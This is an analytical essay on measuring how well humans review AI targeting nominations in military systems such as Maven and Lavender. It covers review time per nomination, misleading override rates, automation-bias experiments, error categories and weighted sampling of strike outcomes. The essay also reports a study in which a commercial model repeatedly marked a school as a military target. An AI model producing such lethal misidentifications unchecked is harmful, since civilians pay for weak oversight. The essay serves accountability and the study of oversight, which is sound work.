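This account doesn't show how many of the targets he accepted were wrong. If nearly all were correct, he was right to accept them, and his growing trust may have been a reasonable response to experience. But his check is useful only when a nomination is wrong, and after a hundred correct ones he has little reason to examine the next one closely.

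### How many minutes each nomination gets

A reviewer who wants to check targets carefully also needs time. Manson puts Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards. These figures don't show how many nominations people reviewed or how many strikes followed. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces a claim that language models make targeting five times faster to an anonymous official in Manson's book. The increase from 1,000 to 5,000 could be the same claim in another form, in which case it may rest on that one source.

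Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated that US forces in the war with Iran had used Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to help deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" within 96 hours. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes his statement as a sworn declaration. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) explains that the government filed it in June 2026 to support its motion to dismiss a lawsuit against a power plant that supplies xAI's data centres. Stanley therefore had a reason to stress how much the military needs Grok, and he did not explain how operators had used it.

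US Central Command counted 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Manson told Hendrix that this pace is not necessarily the result of AI. In a separate interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she explained that the language models speed up the steps around a decision rather than finding targets by scanning images. So Central Command's count is decent evidence of how many targets US forces struck, but weak evidence of what AI contributed.

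The average time a reviewer can spend on a nomination follows from three numbers:

t = R × M / N

The average time available to review each nomination is R × M / N, where R is the number of reviewers on duty, M the minutes available and N the number of nominations. Suppose 20 reviewers are on duty around the clock. This is a plausible number, because CSIS quotes an assessment in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people, using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024, matched the performance of a cell with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Over the 1,440 minutes in a day, the reviewers have 28,800 minutes between them, which allows 28.8 minutes per nomination at 1,000 nominations a day and about 5.8 minutes at 5,000.

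Even these results rest on generous assumptions. Keeping 20 people on duty around the clock takes 60 people working eight-hour shifts. If the cell has only 20 people in total, the averages fall to 9.6 and 1.9 minutes. Some of the 20 will be choosing weapons or talking to pilots instead of reviewing. If two people must review every nomination, each review gets half the time.

Averages also hide the busiest hours. Army leaders want units to be able to make a thousand decisions in one hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. If twenty people split those decisions and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

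The same formula gives 57.6 minutes for each of the 2,000 targets in Iran, but that result means little. It counts only targets that US forces struck, and nobody has published how many nominations the staff reviewed to choose them. If they reviewed five for each target struck, the figure would drop to 11.5 minutes. The figure could also be too low, since several headquarters probably shared the work and planners may have examined many of the fixed targets months earlier. Manson told Hendrix that to judge the vetting, the public would need to know how long the military takes over each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target.

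Commanders can rearrange the formula to calculate how many reviewers they need: R = N × t / M. Two people on duty can review 5,000 nominations a day at 20 seconds each. If tests show that reviewers need 15 minutes per nomination to catch most errors, the same number takes 53 people on duty, and a force that doesn't have them should accept fewer nominations.

CSIS views speed more favourably, arguing that Maven can hasten decisions without any loss of rigour. It quotes Drew Cukor, the first head of Project Maven, who recalled that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. At that ratio, 28.8 minutes of work done the old way included less than one minute of analysis. An analyst with all the sources on one screen could do more checking than that in 5.8 minutes.

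Cukor's ratio is a rough recollection by a man with a stake in the project, but the argument is good. It means that a short review time alone doesn't show that the review was careless. Still, commanders decide whether to use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to handle more targets. If the volume did rise fivefold, much of the time saved went into handling more targets.

### Why the override rate misleads

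The easiest figure to collect about reviewers is the override rate, the share of AI outputs that they reject or change. It doesn't measure whether they reject the right outputs, although a very low rate can look like rubber-stamping and a higher one like care.

Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewer A rejects 50 of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. Reviewer B rejects 5 wrong ones and 45 right ones.

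| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations rejected | 50 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong nominations rejected | 50 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Right nominations rejected | 0 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Errors approved | 50 | 95 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 5.3% | 10% |

Ten percent of the nominations B reviewed were wrong, and so were 10 percent of those she approved, because she rejected 5 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones. Rejecting 5 percent of the nominations at random would, on average, do just as well.

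Two separate rates describe a reviewer better. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong nominations that she rejects. The false rejection rate, f, is the share of right ones that she rejects. If p is the share of nominations that are wrong, then:

override rate = p × c + (1 − p) × f

For A this is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0, and for B it is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05. Both equal 0.05, so the three quantities cannot be worked out from the total alone. The difference between c and f is more informative, because it is 50 percentage points for A and zero for B.

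Changes in the override rate are just as hard to interpret. Suppose an update cuts the number of wrong nominations from 100 to 20, and A still catches half of them. She now rejects 10 nominations instead of 50, so her override rate falls from 5 percent to 1 percent. A commander might conclude that she has become lazy, although she is as careful as before. If he then orders reviewers to reject at least 5 percent of nominations, they can comply by rejecting correct ones.

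Some rejections have nothing to do with errors. A reviewer may turn down a correctly identified launcher because no aircraft is near enough or because another target matters more. Unless staff record the reason, these cases count as overrides and make the human check look better at finding errors than it is.

### What experiments on automation bias have found

How many errors the human check finds depends partly on how readily people defer to software. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in a large early experiment with a security task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. Participants made a choice, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer.

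People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This may mean that a short introductory course could leave staff more likely to defer to AI than no course at all. But the participants were members of the public identifying aircraft in a survey, so the result is only a reason to test whether military training has this effect.

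*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) describes an older and much smaller experiment that came closer to targeting. Eighteen people matched enemy targets with friendly units that could fire on them. In some rounds the software only organised the relevant information, and in others it recommended what to do. When the software was usually right, an occasional wrong recommendation reduced people's accuracy more than occasional wrong information did. When it was less reliable, both reduced accuracy. If the result holds for real targeting staff, a unit would do better to use software that organises information than software that recommends a decision.

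*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Colin Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with more than 500 people. Participants briefly saw pictures marked as showing enemies or civilians, then had to recall which was which and decide whether to fire. A robot commented on each choice. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in about six cases out of ten, although its advice was random.

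That number should be interpreted with care, because the pictures flashed past so quickly that participants had little evidence of their own, and the advice was useless only because the experimenters had made it so. A person who is unsure and believes that her adviser sees better has good reason to listen. The experiment does show how far people will defer on a decision to kill when they can't check the advice. A reviewer who sees a score of 90 percent but no source documents can't check the advice either.

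The effect may be much smaller where specialists can examine the evidence themselves. Emely Rosbach, Jonathan Ganz and colleagues tested 28 trained pathologists in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025). The pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a picture, saw the software's estimate, and could then revise their own. This resembles the work of an image analyst. The software improved their results overall, but in 7 percent of cases they abandoned a correct first estimate after bad advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

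The gap between six in ten and 7 percent is too large to choose a typical figure and apply it to Maven or Lavender. The experiments differed in their tasks, participants and ways of counting, and none involved serving military targeting staff with real lives at stake. A force that wants to know its reviewers' catch rate will therefore have to measure it.

### Testing reviewers with errors that the testers know about

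The most direct test is to give reviewers wrong nominations and count how many they reject. Testers can make these up for an exercise or reuse old cases in which investigators have since established what the target was. The drilling-yard case would make a good test. Testers would give a reviewer the video clip, the 90 percent score and the misleading date as they appeared on the morning of the strike, and see whether she opened the depot entry.

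The mix of test cases should resemble real work. It needs to include correct nominations, since otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. It should also include different kinds of error, because a reviewer who always spots a mislabelled vehicle may never notice an outdated database entry.

Errors should be about as rare in the test as in the field, because people search less carefully for things they seldom find. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues, reports an experiment with simulated airport X-rays. Searchers missed 7 percent of the objects they were looking for when half of the bags contained one, and 30 percent when only one bag in a hundred did. An exercise in which half the nominations are wrong will probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in the field.

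A test with a realistic share of errors has to be long. If one nomination in ten is wrong, a reviewer has to work through 200 to encounter 20 errors. If she catches 10 of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. Pooling results across a unit gives a more precise estimate and avoids judging individuals on too few cases. Testers should also run the exercise at the pace of real operations. Military Times reports that the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn asked in her testimony for realistic time pressure and for checks on whether operators can interrupt the system. Running the same cases at 29 minutes and again at 6 minutes, with different reviewers, would show how the faster pace affects the catch rate.

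Airports go further and plant errors during live work. Software on many X-ray machines occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. Whether or not the screener flags it, they then see a message that it was a test. The method works there because missing a fake weapon harms nobody.

In live targeting, a reviewer who misses a planted error has approved an attack on a real place. Someone would have to withdraw the nomination before an aircraft acted on it, and the tools are designed to shorten the time between nomination and attack. In public demonstrations of Maven described by CSIS, a user picks a target, compares the available weapons and orders the strike in one system. A hidden marker could identify the nomination as a test, but it would be lost as soon as an analyst typed the coordinates into a chat message. An automatic block on the weapon would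 help, but lives would depend on it working every time, and the force can measure how well reviewers catch errors in other ways.

Planted errors can also do slower damage. They can leak into intelligence databases, where other software treats them as facts. Analysts who know about the tests may mistake a real anomaly for a planted one and lose time over it, or assume that someone else is handling it. Testers should therefore keep planted errors on separate equipment that is not connected to weapons or live databases. People may behave better there because they know it is an exercise. Testers can reduce that problem, but not remove it, by mixing replayed cases into routine training shifts without announcing which ones they will score.

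### Measuring review during live operations

A force can also learn from real decisions through blind second review, which doesn't require planted test cases. Another analyst receives the evidence for a past nomination but not the software's label or the first reviewer's decision. A third person examines the cases where the two disagree. The sample has to be random and include rejections, because checking only approvals can't reveal a reviewer who rejects good nominations. Agreement between the analysts doesn't prove they are right, because both may have relied on the same false database entry.

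Another method is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI output. If someone later finds out what the target was, the log will show when reviewers corrected a mistake after seeing the output and when they abandoned a right answer. Judging first may also make reviewers more accurate. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues tested the effect of this order by asking participants to judge whether defendants were guilty. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system reduced accuracy most when participants saw it before making their own judgement.

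Blind review is hard to arrange in targeting because the reviewer usually sees an image only if the software has flagged it. Even with the label hidden, she knows the image was flagged. Mixing in some unflagged images solves this and also lets reviewers find what the software missed. This takes time, so a unit would probably use blind review for a sample of decisions on quiet days and for all of the gravest ones.

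The logs can also show which evidence reviewers opened before they approved. If a unit approves 500 nominations based on written summaries and nobody opens a source document for 450 of them, the reviewers mostly checked whether the summaries sounded sensible. This matters more as language models take over the reading. Maven users process up to 6 million pages of text a day on the Pentagon's top-secret network, according to Stanley's declaration, as reported by C4ISRNET. People can't read all of that, so a reviewer needs to know which few pages support the claim she is reviewing.

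Records of which documents reviewers opened work better as a warning sign than as proof of review. If nobody opened the evidence, nobody checked it on that screen. But opening a document doesn't prove that someone read it, and reviewers who know that their supervisors count clicks will click more. Short written reasons for rejections help show whether a reviewer examined the evidence. "Frame too narrow for a launcher, no guards visible" shows that the reviewer looked at the picture, while forty copies of "insufficient confidence" in one shift suggest that the reviewer was repeating the software's own score.

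### Experienced teams and several layers of approval

A targeting officer could fairly object that all this is about one person at a screen. Real targeting staff have years of training, and an analyst, a supervisor, a lawyer and a commander may all review a nomination before anyone fires.

Extra layers of review help a great deal when the reviewers work independently, but in targeting they often work from the same evidence. If three independent reviewers each catch half of the errors that reach them, 100 wrong nominations fall to 50, then 25, then about 12. Suppose instead that 60 of the 100 errors come from outdated database entries that all three reviewers see and none of them questions. Those 60 all get through and the other 40 fall to 5, so 65 errors remain after the third review, about five times as many as in the first example. In the drilling-yard case, the analyst, the lawyer and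 the commander all depended on one entry about a depot.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested whether a second person helps, in *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000). Participants carried out simulated flight tasks alone or in pairs, with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid had not flagged and to follow its wrong instructions. Training that focused on automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong instructions, but did not reduce the number of events they missed. The participants were students using a flight simulator, so a practised targeting cell may do better, but the result is a reason not to assume so.

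Experience seems to partly protect people from accepting wrong AI suggestions. The clearest figures again come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch, Xue Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly about 20 percent of the time and the most experienced about 45 percent.

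Targeting decisions may also pass through fewer human layers than an organisation chart shows. The people developing Maven told Manson that humans had been present at six points in their decision cycle. She told Hendrix that, with Maven, computers were replacing humans at three of these points and the human role was becoming supervisory at one. Her reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024. The commander still makes the final decision to strike, but fewer people have done the work behind it by hand.

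Catching an error doesn't help if the next people in the chain ignore the warning. Just Security notes that recent reporting suggests commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab, though the Pentagon has not publicly completed its investigation. If the reporting is right, a test that scored only the analysts would have counted this case as a success because someone flagged the problem, even though the strike went ahead.

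The objection is therefore a good reason to test the whole chain instead of a single reviewer. In an exercise, testers can insert 100 wrong target nominations at the start and count how many remain after each review, by the analyst, the supervisor, the lawyer and the commander. They can also record who raised a doubt and what happened to it. Running the same cases with a team that doesn't use the software would show whether the AI-assisted team lets through more errors or fewer. If one stage of review removes almost no errors, the commander can give its staff a different source of evidence or move them to where they would catch more.

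## How can the true error rate be measured?

The error rate is harder to measure in live targeting than in an exercise with planted errors, because nobody knows whether a nomination is right when a reviewer approves it, and often nobody ever finds out. To calculate an error rate for real operations, an armed force needs ground truth, meaning the best independent finding of what each target really was. It also has to choose carefully which cases to check, because checking only the easiest ones can give a misleading error rate.

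### Why a damage assessment can call a mistake a success

In a battle damage assessment after a strike, staff study video or satellite images to see whether the weapon hit the intended spot and whether the building or vehicle can still function. They do not check whether the target was correctly identified, so the first assessment in the drilling-yard case was correct to report a destroyed vehicle.

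*"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) provides the best public evidence of this problem. Oona Hathaway, a law professor, and Azmat Khan, a journalist, analysed more than 1,300 US military assessments of claims that air strikes in Iraq and Syria had harmed civilians between September 2014 and January 2018. Khan had obtained the records through a lawsuit. The article doesn't study AI, but an error rate calculated by checking an AI-DSS against records like these would reflect their faults.

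In March 2017 the US-led coalition struck four sites in Tabqa, Syria, that it believed were two headquarters of the Islamic State group, a weapons factory and a police station. According to the initial damage assessments, each strike went as planned. Claims of civilian deaths then led officers to review the intelligence. The case against one headquarters rested on a single report, almost six months old, that the group's security chief had frequented the building. The intelligence on the weapons factory was ten and 28 months old and showed that the building used to be a bakery and food distribution centre. The officers concluded that the strikes on the two headquarters had killed ten civilians. They rejected the claims about the other two sites for lack of evidence, although they had no video of the strike on the police station.

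A damage assessment can also reinforce a mistake. A task force of US special operations troops was searching the area north of Raqqa in November 2016 for a factory that made explosives. It saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate. When the task force hit a lorry leaving the compound, operators saw what looked like secondary explosions. This seemed to confirm that the compound held explosives, and the task force got approval to strike three buildings. A later review found no ammonium nitrate and no secondary explosions. The blast had reflected off a building close to the lorry, which misled the operators. The reviewers thought the compound was more likely a cotton gin.

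AI could spread such a mistake if engineers retrain a model on past strikes and treat every destroyed target as correctly identified. The model would then be trained to treat the lorry at the gin as an example of an explosives lorry.

### Four kinds of error

A force has to define errors before it can count them. In an error of identity, the target is not what the force thinks it is, as at the cotton gin. In a strike in Ramadi in November 2015, operators saw someone drag an "unknown heavy object" into a building. A later review concluded that the object was a small person, consistent with a child.

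An error of legal status means that the force is wrong about whether it may attack the target. The military took a hospital in Mosul off its restricted list after concluding that civilians had left and that Islamic State used it only as a headquarters and media centre. A week before the strike, it observed children at the building. The strike killed at least four civilians. The military knew that the building was a hospital but was wrong about who was using it. A force can also misidentify a target that it may lawfully attack. The task force that bombed the cotton gin argued afterwards that the gin was a legitimate target anyway, because Islamic State earned money from cotton.

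The force may also identify the right target but strike the wrong place or at the wrong time. In 2016 American officials told Australia that a strike in Mosul had killed Neil Prakash, an Australian who recruited for Islamic State. Months later he turned up alive, trying to cross into Turkey. The US military assessed that the strike had killed four civilians. In another case, New York Times reporters found no evidence of an Islamic State target at a bombed house where twelve civilians had died. The group's fighters slept in a building across the street, which the strike had not hit.

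Finally, the target may be correct but the estimate of civilian presence wrong. In June 2015 the coalition bombed a car bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, at night. Planners expected no civilian deaths, and the nearest structure that concerned them was a shed. They didn't know that displaced families were living around the industrial district. The factory's explosives went off, and as many as 70 civilians died.

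A force should count these errors separately because they need different remedies. A better image model might have recognised the gin but would not have found Prakash. Suppose that 100 strikes include 6 with the wrong identity, 2 with the wrong legal status, 3 at the wrong place or time and 12 with too low an estimate of civilians. An official could truthfully describe identification as 94 percent accurate, although between 12 and 23 of the strikes went wrong in some way, depending on how many contained more than one error.

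### What US strike records miss

Hathaway and Khan found that the video in these assessments was often only seconds or minutes long. Crews had filmed it to judge the effect on the enemy, and nobody was routinely assigned to look for civilian harm. Smoke and roofs hid people. In more than 1,300 records, Hathaway and Khan found only one case of military officials visiting the site, and only one more in which they interviewed survivors or eyewitnesses directly. A former high-level official told Khan that "inside the military, you would almost never know" about a misidentified target.

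Military reviewers rejected most of the claims. They based more than half of these rejections on finding no record of a strike in the area. But the strike logs were unreliable. The coordinates the military gave for the cotton gin point to an empty field more than 100 kilometres from Raqqa, while its own assessment puts the gin 11 kilometres north of the city. One officer wrote that the log "is not accurate and shouldn't be used to identify strikes."

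Missing video can also hide civilian harm. An officer reviewing a February 2017 strike in Mosul had only a few seconds of footage, which showed no casualties. He was about to reject the claim of civilian harm when, after repeated requests, he received more footage showing that the blast had hit civilians. Without it, the records would have listed the strike as having no credible claim of harm. A monitoring programme should label a case "unknown" when such footage is missing, because counting it as a correct strike would make the system's error rate look lower than the evidence supports.

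These gaps also distort the picture of what goes wrong. Misidentification played a part in only 4 percent of the cases that the military accepted as credible, but it was a major factor at 17 percent of the casualty sites that New York Times reporters visited. More than half of the accepted cases involved someone who came into view after the weapon was released. A camera aimed at the target records such accidents well, but it can't show that the people inside a house are a family. The two percentages cover different sets of incidents, so part of the difference may come from which sites the reporters visited. Both are shares of incidents that harmed civilians, so neither is the error rate for all strikes.

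If a force relies on harm reports, its error rate will look too low. Suppose 48 of 800 approved targets, or 6 percent, are wrong. If only 30 percent of errors lead to a report, the force hears of about 14, and the apparent error rate is 1.8 percent. The apparent rate can also change when the true rate doesn't. If an aid group opens an office nearby and the share of errors reported doubles to 60 percent, the apparent rate doubles to 3.6 percent.

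Outsiders may get even less information. US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty assessments with reporters in spring 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026).

### Why rejected and missed targets stay unchecked

The selective labels problem occurs when an earlier decision determines which cases ever get a known outcome. For example, a bank never learns which of the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans.

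In targeting, the cases most likely to get even a poor follow-up check are those that were approved and struck. A rejection leaves no damage to examine, so the case usually ends there. If a reviewer rejected a real launcher, the force may find out when it fires, but will probably not connect the attack with her decision. Targets that the software never flagged leave even less evidence, because no analyst had a reason to open the image.

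A low error rate among strikes may mean that the software is good, or that tired reviewers reject a hundred of its bad nominations a day. A commander who sees only the low rate might decide that the reviewers are no longer needed.

The gap also affects training. Suppose reviewers always reject lorries parked beside mosques, and engineers record each rejection as "not a target". A model trained on these labels learns to ignore lorries beside mosques, including any that carry rockets. Its outputs will match the reviewers' decisions more often, which the engineers may mistake for improvement.

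### How to draw and weigh a random sample

The remedy is to check a random sample of cases from every group. A computer should select each case as soon as the unit makes its decision, before anyone knows the outcome and before the video is lost. Analysts then judge the selected cases again, as in blind second review, but they also need evidence that the first reviewer didn't have, such as later images, another sensor or a witness. If they find an error before the strike, they have to stop the strike, and the case still counts as an error that the first review missed.

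In a hypothetical month, software examines 21,000 vehicles and flags 1,000 as rocket launchers. Reviewers approve 800 and reject the other 200 because they doubt the identification. The monitoring team draws a sample from each group and looks only at identification errors.

| Group | Cases | Checked | Finding in the sample | Estimate for the group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 100 | 6 not launchers | 48 wrong approvals | 22 to 100 |
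| Rejected | 200 | 50 | 20 launchers | 80 launchers rejected | 55 to 108 |
| Not flagged | 20,000 | 400 | 2 launchers | 100 launchers missed | 27 to 361 |

The estimates weight each checked case by the number of cases it represents. The team checked one in eight approvals, so each checked approval counts as eight, and the 6 errors found among them give an estimate of 48. Each checked rejection counts as four, and each checked unflagged case counts as fifty.

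Without the weights, the team would find that 36 of the 150 nominations it checked were wrong, 6 of them approved and 30 rejected, and would report an error rate of 24 percent for the software. That is too high, because the team deliberately checked a larger share of the rejections. The correct estimate gives each group its real share of the nominations:

0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 60% = 16.8%

The software is wrong in about 17 percent of its nominations, but only 6 percent of the approved targets are wrong. Reviewers stopped about 120 of the 168 wrong nominations, or 71 percent. They also rejected about 80 real launchers. Checking approvals alone would have produced only the 6 percent figure.

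The interval shows how far chance might have moved the result. One good method for small samples is the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of errors in the sample, n is the number of cases checked, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For 6 errors in 100, the formula gives 7.63 percent plus or minus 4.85, or about 2.8 to 12.5 percent. Among 800 approvals, that is 22 to 100 wrong targets. If the team repeated the sampling and checking many times, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. The formula is meant for samples from a very large group, but the team checked an eighth of the approvals, so the real uncertainty is slightly smaller.

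Even a range as wide as 22 to 100 rules out some claims. It would be hard to reconcile with a supplier's promise of a 1 percent error rate among approved targets. Checking four times as many approvals roughly halves the width of the range. For example, finding 24 errors in 400 approvals would narrow it to about 4.1 to 8.8 percent.

Even if a random sample of 100 approvals contains no errors, the true error rate could still be 3 percent, which would mean 24 wrong targets among the 800. At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain no errors about one time in twenty, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05.

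The unflagged group is the hardest to measure. Finding two launchers in 400 checks suggests that the software missed 100, but the interval runs from 27 to 361. With about 832 real launchers flagged, the software could have found anywhere from 70 to 97 percent of the launchers in the logs. The sample also covers only vehicles that appear in those logs. To find launchers that the software didn't register as vehicles at all, the team would need people to search random minutes of video or squares of the map.

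Some cases will remain undecided. In November 2025 the US carried out strikes near Jamaame in southern Somalia, where residents described civilian deaths. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths there, but its data also covered ground fighting and could not show who had caused each one. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* reports that US Africa Command concluded that the evidence for its own responsibility fell below its standard of proof, and that it did not specify whether it had interviewed witnesses. Dropping such cases assumes that they resemble the rest, but they may well include a higher share of errors. It is more honest to give a range, counting the undecided cases first as all correct and then as all wrong. If 6 of 100 sampled approvals are wrong and another 10 remain unclear, the share of errors in the sample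 lies between 6 and 16 percent, before accounting for sampling uncertainty.

Checking cases during a war takes time, but it should be possible, at least in territory that the force or a partner controls. At an assumed four hours per case, the 550 checks in the example would take 2,200 hours, more than a year's work for one analyst. A force can reduce this by checking fewer cases where mistakes matter less. Two journalists, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, did a version of this on the ground in Iraq, investigating what coalition air strikes had hit for an article published in the New York Times Magazine in 2017. They picked three areas of Nineveh province as samples, notes the former intelligence officer Paul Pillar. One in five of the strikes that they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate that the coalition acknowledged. They chose the areas themselves, so the result might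 not hold for the whole air war, and a strike that kills civilians may still have hit the intended target. In territory that its side controls, a military with aircraft, interpreters and access to its own logs should be able to do at least as much for a few hundred cases.

### When every reviewer trusts the same bad source

Random sampling reduces bias in the choice of cases but does not correct false evidence. Suppose 11 of 100 approvals are wrong, 5 of them because they rest on outdated database entries. If the blind analysts consult the same database, they will miss those 5 and report an error rate of 6 percent. Checking 10,000 approvals instead of 100 would produce an interval of about 5.6 to 6.5 percent, which looks precise but excludes the true rate of 11 percent.

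The strike on the school in Minab may be a real example of shared bad intelligence. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an article in Albanian, cites Bloomberg's report that outdated intelligence and excessive reliance on Maven both played a role at US Central Command. If so, a second analyst working from the same target file could well have approved the school as a target too.

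One way to find such errors is to check some of the approvals that analysts judged correct against evidence from outside the targeting system, such as a site visit, a phone call to a neighbour, property records or a recent commercial satellite image. If the team checks 20 of the 94 "correct" approvals and finds one error, the other 74 probably contain a few more. One error is too few for a reliable estimate, but the team can search for other approvals that rest on the same source.

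If a force used another AI model for the second review to save money, it would need to test that model against known cases before treating its agreement as confirmation. Albeu describes a study in which Vals AI, a research institute, showed current models satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, one of which included a playground with children. The commercial model Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69 percent of the standard tests, the same mistake made by the people who planned the strike, even though the images were recent. Results differed widely between developers, and the study doesn't show how a military's own version would perform.

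### The sample behind Lavender's 90 percent

Before the army began using Lavender on a mass scale in Gaza, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected, according to sources in Yuval Abraham's investigation, which the political website iSideWith quotes. They found that Lavender was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. About two weeks into the war, the army then approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists, which had previously been only an auxiliary tool.

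If the account is correct, the army was sensible to draw a random sample, and the sample was large enough for its purpose. The sources said only that it contained "several hundred" cases. With 30 errors in an assumed 300 cases, the Wilson interval for the error rate is about 7 to 14 percent.

A bigger problem is what the staff counted as correct. Hamas ran Gaza's civil government as well as an armed wing, so "affiliation" could in principle cover a clerk in a ministry. The staff could correctly identify someone as affiliated with Hamas even if the army could not legally attack that person. Longreads notes that Lavender was known to occasionally mark people with only a loose connection to militant groups. The measured error rate could change considerably depending on whether the staff counted those cases as errors.

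The passage also doesn't explain what evidence the staff used. If they looked up each name in the same files Lavender had drawn its data from, they were partly testing whether the software had read those files correctly. Because they sampled only people Lavender had selected, the 90 percent figure doesn't measure how many militants Lavender missed.

It also does not cover the later steps. Suppose that Lavender is right about 90 percent of the people it flags and that the tracking software then finds the right house in 90 percent of cases. If the two kinds of error are independent, only 81 percent of strikes would be aimed at the right person in the right house. That figure does not account for anyone else living there.

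Abraham describes the check but doesn't mention any repeat. Repeating it would have mattered because people in Gaza fled their homes in huge numbers and changed phones, and because lowering the cut-off score to produce more names usually lets in more mistakes. A figure from the second week of the war therefore can't be used as Lavender's accuracy for the months that followed.

The Israeli military denies that Lavender is a list of people it may attack, so it would presumably also dispute what the 90 percent figure measured. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems. Outsiders could resolve much of the uncertainty if they had the sample of a few hundred names, the evidence used for each and the definition of a correct answer.

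### Somalia before and after Maven

When a force publishes no error rate, outsiders can only compare the harm before and after it adopts a system. Namir Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), a study for Airwars, a non-profit that records civilian harm, does this for Somalia. It relies on Katrina Manson's reporting that Maven arrived at Baledogle, an air base used by US special forces, in December 2017. The Intercept also published the study in November 2026, under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

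Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises Airwars' figures on strikes that sources attributed to US forces. In the two years before Maven's arrival, Airwars counted 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths. In the two years afterwards, it counted 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths. The share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians rose from about 1 in 7 to more than 1 in 5.

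Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. The rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 is also less certain than it looks, because it compares roughly 9 of 64 strikes with 31 of 153. If the risk per strike had not changed, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in four or five.

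American policy changed during the same period, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" in March 2017. Until then, US forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The new rules were looser and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Looser rules would probably lead to more strikes and more civilian harm per strike, with or without AI.

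The timing can partly separate the effect of the new rules from that of Maven, because US forces worked under the rules without Maven for about eight months of 2017. If the share of harmful strikes had already risen in those months, the rules would be the more likely cause. If it rose only after December, there would be more reason to suspect Maven. With so few strikes, though, the cause might well remain unclear.

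The counts are minimum figures. Other states also operate in Somalia, and *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes*, from the Washington think tank New America, warns that broad criteria like those of Airwars risk attributing those states' strikes to the United States. But the official figures are hardly a better guide. The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars had found between 71 and 139 civilian deaths in 31 better-documented cases since 2007, while US Africa Command had by then acknowledged two.

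The largest gap is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Maven's part in a 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha became public only in 2026. Suppose Maven contributed to 30 of the 153 strikes in Somalia. Civilians might have been harmed in 3 of those 30 and 28 of the other 123, which would make the strikes with AI less than half as likely to harm civilians. The numbers might instead be 12 of 30 and 19 of 123, which would make them more than twice as likely. The total is 31 harmful strikes in both cases, so it can't show which is correct. Maven may also have contributed to very few of the strikes, since the first special operators to receive it in Somalia disconnected it.

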